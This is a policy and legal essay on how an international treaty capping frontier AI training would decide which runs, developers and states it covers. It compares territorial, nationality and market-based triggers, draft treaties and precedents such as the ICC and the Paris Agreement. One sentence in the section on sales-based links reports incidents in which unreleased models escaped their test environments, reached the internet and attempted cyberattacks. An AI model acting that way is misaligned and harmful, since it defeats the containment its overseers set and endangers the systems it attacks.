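# Jurisdictional triggers for an international treaty on frontier AI training

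## What a jurisdictional trigger is and why a training treaty needs one

A jurisdictional trigger is the treaty rule that places an activity, or the people behind it, under the authority of a state or an international body. In a treaty on frontier AI training, the trigger would determine which training runs and developers the treaty covers. A frontier training run here means training a general-purpose AI model at a scale above the treaty's threshold. Drafters usually measure that scale in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

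No treaty of this kind exists, though researchers and campaigners have proposed several. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards and found that most would regulate models above a compute threshold, with suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A threshold sets how large a training run must be for the treaty to apply, but doesn't specify whose runs are covered or where they must take place.

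In an invented example, a company is registered in state A, and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the corporate group, is in state B. The company rents chips in data centres in C and D and trains a single model across both sites, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP in C and 2 × 10^26 in D. Most of its engineers are nationals of E. Each site's share is above every figure in the review, so nobody can dispute the run's size. Which of the five states must be parties to the treaty, meaning they have accepted its obligations, before it covers this run?

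Which states need to join depends on the trigger. Under a compute-location trigger, which applies the treaty where the chips are, C and D matter, and C's membership alone covers only three fifths of the computation. Under a developer-nationality trigger, the state that matters is A, B or E, depending on whether the drafters define nationality by the company's registration, its ultimate parent or its staff. The run would therefore fall outside a compute-location treaty ratified only by A, B and E, or a developer-nationality treaty ratified only by C and D.

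### States that stay outside the treaty

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. For an obligation, Article 35 requires that the parties intend to create it and that the third state expressly accept it in writing. For a right, Article 36 presumes the third state's assent unless there is some sign to the contrary. The parties to a training treaty could therefore offer D a share of the benefits of AI without waiting for D's signature, but they could not cap the computing in D's data centres without its written acceptance.

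*Article 34*, a commentary, explains that lawyers base the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states. They do not treat it as absolute. Article 38 of the convention allows a treaty rule to bind outsiders once it has become customary law, which develops from what states generally do and accept as legally required. A training treaty is unlikely to bind outsiders this way. If the states with the leading developers stay out and keep permitting large runs, their conduct is evidence against the custom.

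The rule protects states, though, not companies. Suppose C is a party and A is not, and A's company is renting chips in C. C can apply its own law to whatever happens in its data centres, so the treaty can reach A's company without putting any obligation on A. Much of the argument over triggers is about how far parties can regulate foreign companies in this way before a non-party regards the result as an indirect obligation on itself.

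Some defaults in the Vienna Convention also affect the drafting. A treaty binds each party across its entire territory unless the parties intend otherwise (Article 29), so C could not quietly exclude a province full of data centres. A party cannot use its own domestic law to justify failing to perform the treaty (Article 27). And a treaty does not normally apply to acts that took place before it entered into force for the state concerned (Article 28), so a model that finished training the month before would not be covered unless the drafters provided for it.

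### Making rules and enforcing them

The American Society of International Law (ASIL) follows a standard division of jurisdiction into three parts: a country's ability to apply its law to people and conduct, to subject them to its courts, and to compel compliance or punish noncompliance. The first and last matter most for a training treaty, because a state often has authority to make rules about conduct abroad but no authority to enforce them there.

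The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, lists the grounds on which a state may make rules. A state may regulate conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part on its territory, and it may regulate its nationals at home and abroad. It may also regulate foreign conduct that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect on its territory, and some foreign conduct that threatens its security. All are subject to further limits.

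On that list, several states can claim jurisdiction over the invented run at once. C and D can rely on territory, A on the company's nationality, and E on the engineers. B can regulate the parent and order it to control its subsidiary, though B's power to regulate a foreign subsidiary directly is more contested. International law does not require a choice among these states, but a treaty has to make one, or at least specify which part of the job belongs to each party.

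The effects ground would make a poor trigger for training, even though people who worry about frontier AI worry about harm that crosses borders. Any harm would come after the run, when it is too late to stop the run. And if a dangerous model could do damage anywhere, every state would have a claim over every large run, so the trigger would not distinguish which states have jurisdiction over which runs.

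Enforcement jurisdiction is much narrower. The usual authority for this is a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, about Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision at sea. The court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another" without a rule permitting it. It also held that this limit does not stop a state from exercising jurisdiction in its own territory over acts that took place abroad.

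In the example, A may forbid its company to train above the threshold anywhere in the world. It may fine the company at home and prosecute directors it finds there, but it may not send inspectors into the data centre in C to count chips unless C lets them in. C can enter the building and switch off the power, but the money, the management and perhaps the only copy of the training plan are elsewhere. Under the *Lotus* judgment, the permissive rule can come from a convention, so C gives its permission if it ratifies a treaty with an inspection clause. Otherwise, A is limited to what it can learn and do at home.

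### Two kinds of trigger

Writers on AI treaties often ask whether an agreement would "cover" a developer, and they can mean either of two things by it.

One kind of trigger determines which developers a state party must control under its own law. The treaty places a duty on the state, its legislature passes a statute, and its regulator licenses the training run or stops it. If the state does nothing, it has broken the treaty, but the developer may have broken no law. The other kind determines when an international body may act against a developer directly, for instance by opening an investigation or imposing a fine, whether or not the state has met its own duty under the treaty.

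Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, similarly distinguishes two ways to bind private AI labs. States could promise to implement the treaty in domestic law, or the treaty could impose obligations directly on corporations, which he notes is less common in international law. He adds that even with direct obligations, states would probably still have the main responsibility for enforcement. A treaty can therefore give a company duties without giving anyone the means to enforce them.

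The same link, such as a company's registration in state A, can define either A's duty to regulate or the cases that an international inspectorate may open. The second use is politically much harder to accept, because a government might readily promise to police its own companies and still refuse to let foreigners judge them.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would have authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. If each institute pauses runs under its own country's law, the treaty only has to divide developers among the parties. If the network can order a pause over a government's objection, the treaty also needs a rule on when an outside body may act, and governments have to accept that rule.

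### The International Criminal Court as a model

The leading example of an international body that acts against private persons is the International Criminal Court, which states created through a 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute, to try genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The court may act if the conduct occurred on the territory of a party to the treaty or if the accused is a national of a party (Article 12). A state outside the treaty can also accept the court's jurisdiction over a particular crime committed on its territory or by one of its nationals. Separately, the UN Security Council can refer a situation to the court's prosecutor (Article 13) without the consent of the state of territory or of nationality. Whichever basis applies, a rule called complementarity requires the court to turn a case away if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting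 it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely (Article 17).

The drafters chose these routes, and states have varied them. For aggression, states agreed to a narrower rule under which the court has no jurisdiction over acts committed by a non-party's nationals or on its territory, unless the Security Council refers the situation.

Oscar Pearce argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) that anyone designing an AI treaty should study the International Criminal Court (ICC) closely. Proposals for a moratorium on advanced AI borrow from arms control and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Pearce thinks these are the wrong precedents because AI development is likely to take place in the private sector. A cap on compute would regulate companies and individual researchers, and the ICC is the main international mechanism for enforcing obligations on individuals.

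Pearce also identifies a gap that national regulators cannot easily close alone. A company might do unlawful development work in one country and benefit from it in another, which he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole". Each regulator can inspect operations on its own soil, but it is unreasonable to expect any of them to review what the company does everywhere else. Pearce draws three lessons from the International Criminal Court. Drafters could borrow complementarity rather than build a jurisdictional regime from scratch. They could also borrow the cooperation duties in Part 9 of the Rome Statute, since data centres, staff and companies may all be in different countries and an enforcement body that cannot compel help from third parties would be ineffective. Finally, they could learn from the court's political troubles over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy.

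Pearce concedes that the ICC tries natural persons, whereas an AI treaty would probably apply to corporations. He also concedes that the court's cases involve crimes arguably far more heinous than a developer exceeding a permitted limit, and that the court is often criticized even for the work states designed it to do. He thinks governments are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court, and he sets the politics aside by assuming that states already support binding rules.

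The first concession matters more than it may seem to. If the Rome Statute's rules were applied unchanged to the invented run, C and D would count because the computing takes place there, and E would count because the engineers are its nationals. The company's registration in A and its parent in B would be irrelevant to the nationality test, because the court has no jurisdiction over companies. A and B would matter only if some of the accused were their citizens, or if prosecutors could show that part of the conduct, such as a manager's order to begin training, took place there. A treaty aimed at corporations would have to rewrite the nationality test, and its drafters would again have to choose between registration and ultimate parent.

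Complementarity does not fill that gap either, because it only settles whether a national authority or the international body goes first once both have jurisdiction. The link that gives the international body jurisdiction has to come from elsewhere, as it does in Articles 12 and 13 of the Rome Statute. Pearce's case for international oversight seems sound to me on the loophole, but it leaves the question of the trigger unresolved.

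### What the existing AI treaty covers

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe (2024) accepts in its explanatory report that these can include voluntary measures. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, and the convention does not cover national defence.

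This was a deliberate bargain. Drawing on interviews with participants, Hoxtell (2025) recounts in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that EU officials wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right for states to opt out. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, and its position prevailed. On national security, by contrast, US officials wanted those uses inside the treaty, but the European Commission had no mandate to agree. Hoxtell concludes that the treaty exempts most private-sector activity. That fairly describes its practical effect, although the duty to address private-sector risks is formally binding.

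Another exemption matters more for training runs. Under Article 3, the convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups had pressed for obligations at the research stage, but government officials resisted because they feared stifling innovation. Even if all five states in the example joined and chose to apply the principles to companies, the run would still normally be outside the convention while it was under way. The model's design and development would in principle have to comply once the developer released it, but that is too late for a treaty meant to limit training.

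The convention also lacks the five ratifications it needs to enter into force, three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in mid-June 2026, but the Dutch government's record of the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, showed only the European Union's ratification by the end of that month. In its declaration on companies, the EU undertakes to apply the convention's principles to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. This link depends on the market rather than on the location of the chips or the nationality of the developer, and it would not cover a model that a company trained and kept in-house.

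### Four positions on the trigger

A treaty on training would therefore have to go well beyond anything governments have accepted. There are four main positions on how it should bring developers under its rules.

- The treaty should wait for the consent of the main developers' home states, in practice the United States and China, as in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research nonprofit; in the example, that means A or B.
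- The treaty should cover every training run on a party's territory, whoever the developer is, which puts the weight on C and D.
- The treaty should cover a party's companies and citizens wherever they train, so that A, B or E could each bring in some part of the operation.
- The UN Security Council should be able to bring in states that refuse, in which case the run could fall under the treaty with none of the five as a party.

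## Position one: the home states of the main developers must consent

A treaty on frontier training can do little about companies whose governments don't join it, and nearly all the main developers are American or Chinese. Since no state may enforce its rules on foreign soil without permission, other governments have few ways to act against a company that keeps its chips, staff and models at home. People who hold this position think the choice of trigger is secondary, because the treaty's success depends on whether the American and Chinese governments both ratify it.

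The US and Chinese governments already exercise part of the control a treaty would need. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing regime in which American officials use export controls to decide which US models companies may release, and to whom. China has a review system for AI-generated content that it could easily adapt to hold back unsafe models, and it is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. These controls apply to release rather than training, so they are only partial evidence, but they show that each government can hold back models its own developers have already built.

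Home-state consent also matters for trust. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that states will probably accept long restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same. If American inspectors cannot see inside Chinese data centres, ratification by other countries will not reassure the United States, and the same holds for China.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the US alone. If the US and China made a deal but nobody enforced it on the rest of the world, the next closest developer would likely take a couple of years to catch up. So even by MIRI's own reasoning, ratification by both countries is necessary but not enough.

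The six-month figure is open to challenge. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, but argues that Chinese labs keep pace partly by training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that American labs have already proved. Without a leader to follow, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American labs' compute or methods would remove a sizeable part of the American lead but probably not all of it. This conclusion strengthens the case for regulating without an agreement.

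If the treaty aims to slow down and stay ahead, ChinaTalk's argument makes Chinese ratification look less essential than MIRI suggests. But the argument does little to weaken the case for Chinese consent if the aim is to stop anyone from training models above a fixed size, because a Chinese company could still train a prohibited model, even if it took an extra year.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wrote out a complete treaty, in fifteen articles with commentary. Its purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, the draft limits runs by size:

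- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run beforehand, hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. Inspectors must approve the run in writing before it starts.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

For models that already exist, further training above 10^23 FLOP is prohibited too. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The hypothetical run in the previous section, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is 500 times the 10^24 FLOP cap.

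To make the cap enforceable, each party must move every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a realistic rate, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a developer with a small unmonitored cluster could exceed 10^22 FLOP but would struggle to exceed 10^24.

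The treaty's procedures require the consent of both governments. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus, funds the budget, and must approve any surprise inspection. Either member can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Inspectors representing both countries must be physically present to approve a mid-sized run, so a French company training a 10^23 FLOP model in France would need signatures from an American and a Chinese official. The council's members may admit other states later.

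*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes a 15-seat council instead of a two-member one. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. Most decisions need only a majority, so other states could outvote the United States and China together on an inspection. This version may appeal more to other states than the two-member council, but it gives the United States and China more reason to refuse, since they would have to accept decisions they had opposed.

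### What "jurisdiction" means in the draft

Article I of the MIRI draft requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV forbids each party to permit a prohibited training run by "any entity within its jurisdiction". The treaty's coverage depends on what "jurisdiction" means, but Scher and colleagues never define it, although their twenty definitions are precise enough to give the bandwidth at which separate machines count as one cluster.

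The text uses both "jurisdictions" and "borders", so "jurisdictions" presumably covers more than territory. It might add only places a state controls abroad, such as a military base, or it might add companies registered under the state's law, wherever they operate. In the invented example, state A's company trains in C and D. A has no obligation regarding that run under the first reading but must stop it under the second. No clause mentions nationals abroad, although the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model several of their articles, has such a clause for individuals.

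Two other passages could help a lawyer who wanted to hold A responsible. Article I also forbids a party to "permit" activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, and this duty has no territorial limit. Under Article II, AI development that breaks the size limits without authorisation counts as an attempt at superintelligence. Together, these passages suggest that A breaches the treaty if it knowingly lets its company train above the cap in C. The argument is reasonable, but A's lawyers could reply that the article on training is more specific and includes the words "within its jurisdiction".

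The commentary considers operations split between countries, but only for research. Article VIII forbids parties to fund, host, supervise or supply prohibited research. Scher and colleagues explain that they listed so many verbs to catch a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would be responsible for its own part. Scher and colleagues wrote no such list for training runs, and copying this one into Article IV would close most of the gap.

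The gap is harmless if every relevant state is a party to the treaty, because C and D then have their own duty to stop the run. The problem arises when C stays out and rents its chips to A's company. The draft's remedy is to cut off C's supply of chips rather than regulate A's company, but this doesn't affect the chips C already has.

### Rival drafts

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, takes nearly the opposite view of consent. His treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. Scholefield and colleagues think their proposed treaty would need the United States and China as parties "to be effective", but this is a judgement about results, not a legal condition.

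| Draft | Limit on training | Whose consent it needs | Who decides afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | The US and China in practice; no entry-into-force clause | The US and China, by consensus |
| If Anyone Builds It | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | No entry-into-force clause | A 15-member council, mostly by majority |
| Miotti | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; safeguards above 10^21 | Any two states | Yearly conferences, until the parties create an agency |
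| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a threshold that AI safety institutes set | The US and China, for the treaty to be effective | The institutes; states carry out any pause |

Miotti's bar is so low that two states such as Iceland and Fiji could bring his treaty into force, and it would then restrain no frontier training run. Both countries would still have to prohibit many of the leading American and Chinese models, because the ban covers the use and possession of systems above 10^24 FLOP as well as their development. The first states to join would give up the technology while the developers' home states gave up nothing, which would do little to attract a third state.

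Starting small still has some merit, because a treaty in force has meetings, a budget and a text that later governments can join without reopening the negotiation. Scholefield and colleagues report that some proposals favour a treaty between two states as more feasible in the short term, and that the campaign group PauseAI would begin with the United States and China and then bring in the EU. Miotti's clause works rather well if the first two parties are the United States and China, but his draft doesn't require that.

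### Entry-into-force conditions

Drafters can make this consent a legal requirement through an entry-into-force condition, which sets the number or list of states that must ratify before a treaty binds anyone. Scher and colleagues start a 120-day deadline for locating chips on the day their agreement enters into force, but they set no condition for its entry into force. Under the default in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty would then enter into force once every state that negotiated it had consented. If only the United States and China negotiate, each can block the treaty, as MIRI presumably intends, but if forty states negotiate, any one of them can block it.

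The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the standard example of the risk in requiring a long list of states to ratify. Its drafters required ratification by 44 named states, those that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force three decades later. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed and never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The drafters wanted to prevent any state with nuclear potential from staying out while the others were bound, but the requirement gave each of those states a veto. A preparatory commission has built most of the treaty's monitoring network and runs it, but no state has to accept on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force.

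To enter into force, the Paris Agreement on climate change needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It met this condition and entered into force in November 2016, less than a year after governments adopted it. China and the United States, which together produced about 38% of emissions, joined in September 2016. Their joining made the early date possible, but neither had a veto, because the other countries produced about 62% of emissions and could in principle have met the condition alone.

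A share condition can also shift the veto to an unexpected state. The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, counted only industrialised countries' emissions towards its 55% threshold. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a better model for AI. It required ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, plus forty other states. France and China also had nuclear weapons, but their ratification was not required. The treaty entered into force without them in 1970, and both joined in 1992. A training treaty could similarly require ratification by two named states and a modest number of others. Neither named state would then be bound without the other, and no other state would have a veto.

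In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority. Joining this way is much quicker, but a later president can withdraw just as quickly, and China would know that when deciding what to offer in return.

### What a compute-share condition would require

A formula like the Paris Agreement's, using shares of the world's AI computing power instead of emissions, would be a poor substitute for a list of named states because the United States has so much more computing power than China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If no other country had any, the United States would hold 16/17 of the total, or 94%, and China 6%.

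A state can block a share condition only if the combined share of all the other states falls short of the threshold. At a threshold of 55%, the United States can block the treaty because the other states hold 6%, but China cannot because the others hold 94%. China's ratification would be indispensable only if the threshold were above 94%. If other countries held a more realistic share, such as 20%, the United States would have about 75% and China just under 5%. The threshold would then have to be even higher, above 95%, and any other country with 5% would also get a veto.

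A Paris-style formula based on shares of compute would thus give the United States a veto but let the treaty enter into force without China, the only other country with developers close to the frontier. Emissions shares worked better for the climate treaty because the two largest emitters produced similar amounts. In AI, a country's share of compute is a poor measure of how much its absence would hurt the treaty.

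The formula also needs numbers that nobody has agreed on, a problem that naming the two states avoids. The Paris negotiators used emissions figures that governments had already reported. Under the MIRI draft, parties submit a register of their chips within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, which is too late to decide whether it should take effect. Governments could fix the shares in an annex beforehand, but the stock of chips grows so fast that the annex would soon be out of date. They would also have to decide whether a chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents counts toward the share of Malaysia, the United States or China.

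### Making it costly to stay out

If a state's consent is indispensable, it has great bargaining power as a holdout, and the usual response is to make staying out expensive. The best-known example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties agreed to ban imports of those chemicals from non-parties, and later exports to them, but exempted any non-party that could show it was following the rules anyway. Every UN member state eventually joined, partly because of the trade limits, but also because substitutes became available and richer parties paid the conversion costs of poorer ones.

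The MIRI draft applies the same idea to chips. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties, and requires authorisation to sell them even ordinary advanced chips. Trade in AI chips between parties has a presumption of approval. Non-parties could still rent computing power in parties' monitored data centres, though Scher and colleagues mention that parties could ban this too.

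Such a policy is practicable because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the process requires. The treaty therefore needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Taiwan as well as the consent of the developers' home states. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and it could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear inspections, under which Taiwan, though not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts inspectors through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

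Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a broader trade sanction in 2023, which Scholefield and colleagues describe. An International AI Organisation would certify states, rather than companies, for compliance with common standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Within each certified state, companies would need a licence to train above a compute threshold, and data centres could refuse unlicensed customers. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and the sharing of benefits are the most promising incentives for joining a treaty. They cite research by Steven Hoffman and others that found treaties more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms.

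All three schemes work only against outsiders who need what the members have. The United States and the European producers were in the Montreal Protocol from the start. An AI treaty that includes the United States can threaten outsiders with the loss of chips and a large market. Without the United States, the members would have much less to withhold, and Trager's scheme would cut them off from the best AI products. Scholefield and colleagues likewise say that the incentive would be powerful if the leading states adopted it. Trade limits can extend a treaty that the leading states have accepted to other states, but they are a weak substitute for the leading states' consent.

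Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could in theory get around an American veto by refusing to supply chips and chipmaking equipment to any state outside the treaty, including the United States. AI chips usually last only a few years in service, so the refusal would hurt before long. None of the drafts proposes this, and it is hard to imagine, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American military protection and the United States would keep its existing chips throughout the dispute. Still, the possibility shows that the American veto is political rather than legal or technical.

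China is harder than most states to pressure by withholding chips. Its companies still depend on American chips, according to 80,000 Hours, and GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* points to smuggling as a sign of how much they want them. But the Tech Trenches blog post *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* reports that when the United States offered to sell China one of its better chips again, Beijing told companies to pause their orders and buy Chinese ones. It also quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from about 95% to effectively zero. Both accounts can be true, since a government may accept a shortage now to avoid depending on a rival later. If Beijing is doing this, the threat to withhold chips becomes weaker every year.

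Technical progress weakens this position further. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below even MIRI's reporting threshold. Far more countries could then train it with chips they already had. Barnett argues for a deal between the two powers on the assumption that they are the main developers and that each can bring its allies along. He warns that such a deal gets harder as AI development spreads and as more states align with neither side.

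The MIRI draft also allows stronger measures against a holdout that trade restrictions do not move. Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" against any state, party or not, that is about to build superintelligence. These include sabotage by cyberattack and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The parties promise one another not to treat such a strike as aggression, but that promise cannot bind a holdout, which never agreed to it and keeps all its rights under the UN Charter. The article also cites the right of self-defence, but it is very doubtful that this right covers a strike on a data centre before any attack has happened.

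### Links based on sales

The European Union regulates American developers without American consent. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and imposes extra duties on companies whose models are trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company that breaks the rules can lose access to the market. Few developers want to give up European customers, so the law has some influence on how they prepare a model in California or Hangzhou.

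This is the best existing counterexample to position one, and a group of states with large markets could copy it in a treaty. They would regulate sales in their own territory, so the rule against binding non-parties would not prevent this.

As with the EU's declaration under the Council of Europe convention, the problem is a model that a company keeps in-house, perhaps for its own research or to train the next model. A company could also sell its model everywhere except in the treaty's member states. Either way, the training run that the treaty is meant to limit would go ahead. The AI Act has the same gap because it exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

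*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) opens with several incidents in which powerful unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. A jurisdictional link based on sales would not have covered those models at the time. Such a link can support a training treaty by giving companies a reason to document their training runs, but it applies too late to prevent a run.

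### Where consent stands

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit training. They have discussed AI on and off since their first official dialogue on it, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, in the newsletter Sinocism, would build on those steps with quarterly meetings and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Even that proposal leaves comprehensive AI governance aside, and Bill doubts that the politics will allow it.

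Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026 with AI on the agenda. Tech Trenches, citing Nikkei and Reuters, lists each side's aims going into the visit, and neither list includes a cap on training. The Americans wanted help against cyberattacks that use AI, an exchange of threat information between the two countries' labs, and a discussion of Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models. The Chinese wanted looser controls on chips and on high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need.

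Relations were warmer after the visit, according to GZERO Media, but chips remained a source of tension. In November, days before the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen, the Trump administration issued a rule against overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also added licence requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. GZERO Media expects Congress to add more controls. Washington could offer to ease the controls in treaty negotiations, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that any limit on AI is meant to keep China behind.

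Scher and colleagues expected slow progress and outlined a process in stages. In the first, the two governments issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, they open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and tell each other about large training runs in advance. They negotiate a cap only in the third. The aims reported for September belong to the first stage or the beginning of the second.

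In the United States, some of the pressure for a deal comes from the industry. Salib reports that by early October 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to pace AI development. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty*, a hostile response to the statement, argues that nobody could verify Chinese compliance, so a deal would slow only the United States. The worry is reasonable, but the claim that verification is impossible is overstated. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. It is unknown whether China would accept similar inspections for AI.

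Salib's main argument concerns what China would accept. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) had already argued for cooperation. By October 2026, Goldstein and Salib were writing that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. If throttling means restricting China's supply of chips, the threat is stronger now than it will be once China can make enough of its own.

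Their point about second place also affects the kind of limit a treaty can contain. If both countries slow down in proportion, the United States keeps its lead, and China has little reason to sign. A single cap, such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, would hold American and Chinese developers to the same maximum size of training run. China could accept that more easily, but the United States would give up most of the advantage of having 16 times the computing power. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement.

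## Position two: cover every training run on a party's territory

A trigger based on where the compute is located would let other governments act without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Each party would forbid training above the threshold in any data centre on its territory, whether the company is American, Chinese or local.

The main legal advantage is that the host state can both make the rule and enforce it on site, which the developer's home state cannot do. In the invented example, C can inspect its own data centre or cut the power without anyone's permission.

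### Few sites, and fixed ones

Frontier training also happens in data centres that are hard to move or disguise. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, covered 99 AI sites in November 2026. Their computing equipment alone could draw 15.7 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about as much capacity as 1.5 million H100s. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites covered at the time had 44% of the world's AI computing power.

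Companies now build the largest sites in under two years, but that is still much longer than a training run of a few months. A developer whose host country joins the treaty in the middle of a run therefore cannot move the cluster to another country to finish it.

The first Colossus site, also in Memphis, shows how much influence a host has even without a treaty. The local utility supplied 150 megawatts and planned to add another 150, and xAI, which ran the site, needed permits for the gas turbines it installed there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the permits allowed 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. It adds that xAI began removing the extra ones after public complaints, and that satellite images from October showed 12. A national government with a licensing law could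 do much more. However, a site that makes its own power can keep running when the utility disconnects it, so the host also needs authority over generators and fuel.

Inspection needs no new technology either. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that international inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had physical access. A host state can grant that access.

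### How visible is a training run?

Satellite images show buildings, which are only indirect evidence of training runs. The Federation of American Scientists found that the images work well for following construction at a known site, but poorly for finding unknown sites or judging what happens inside a finished one. Khazna, the company in charge of a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, exaggerated its progress. It announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. Satellite images could not have shown how many chips Khazna later installed or what they were computing.

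Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements and news reports among the group's main ways of finding sites, so the group could miss a site that nobody mentions. Once analysts have located a site, they can learn a good deal about it without the host's help. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

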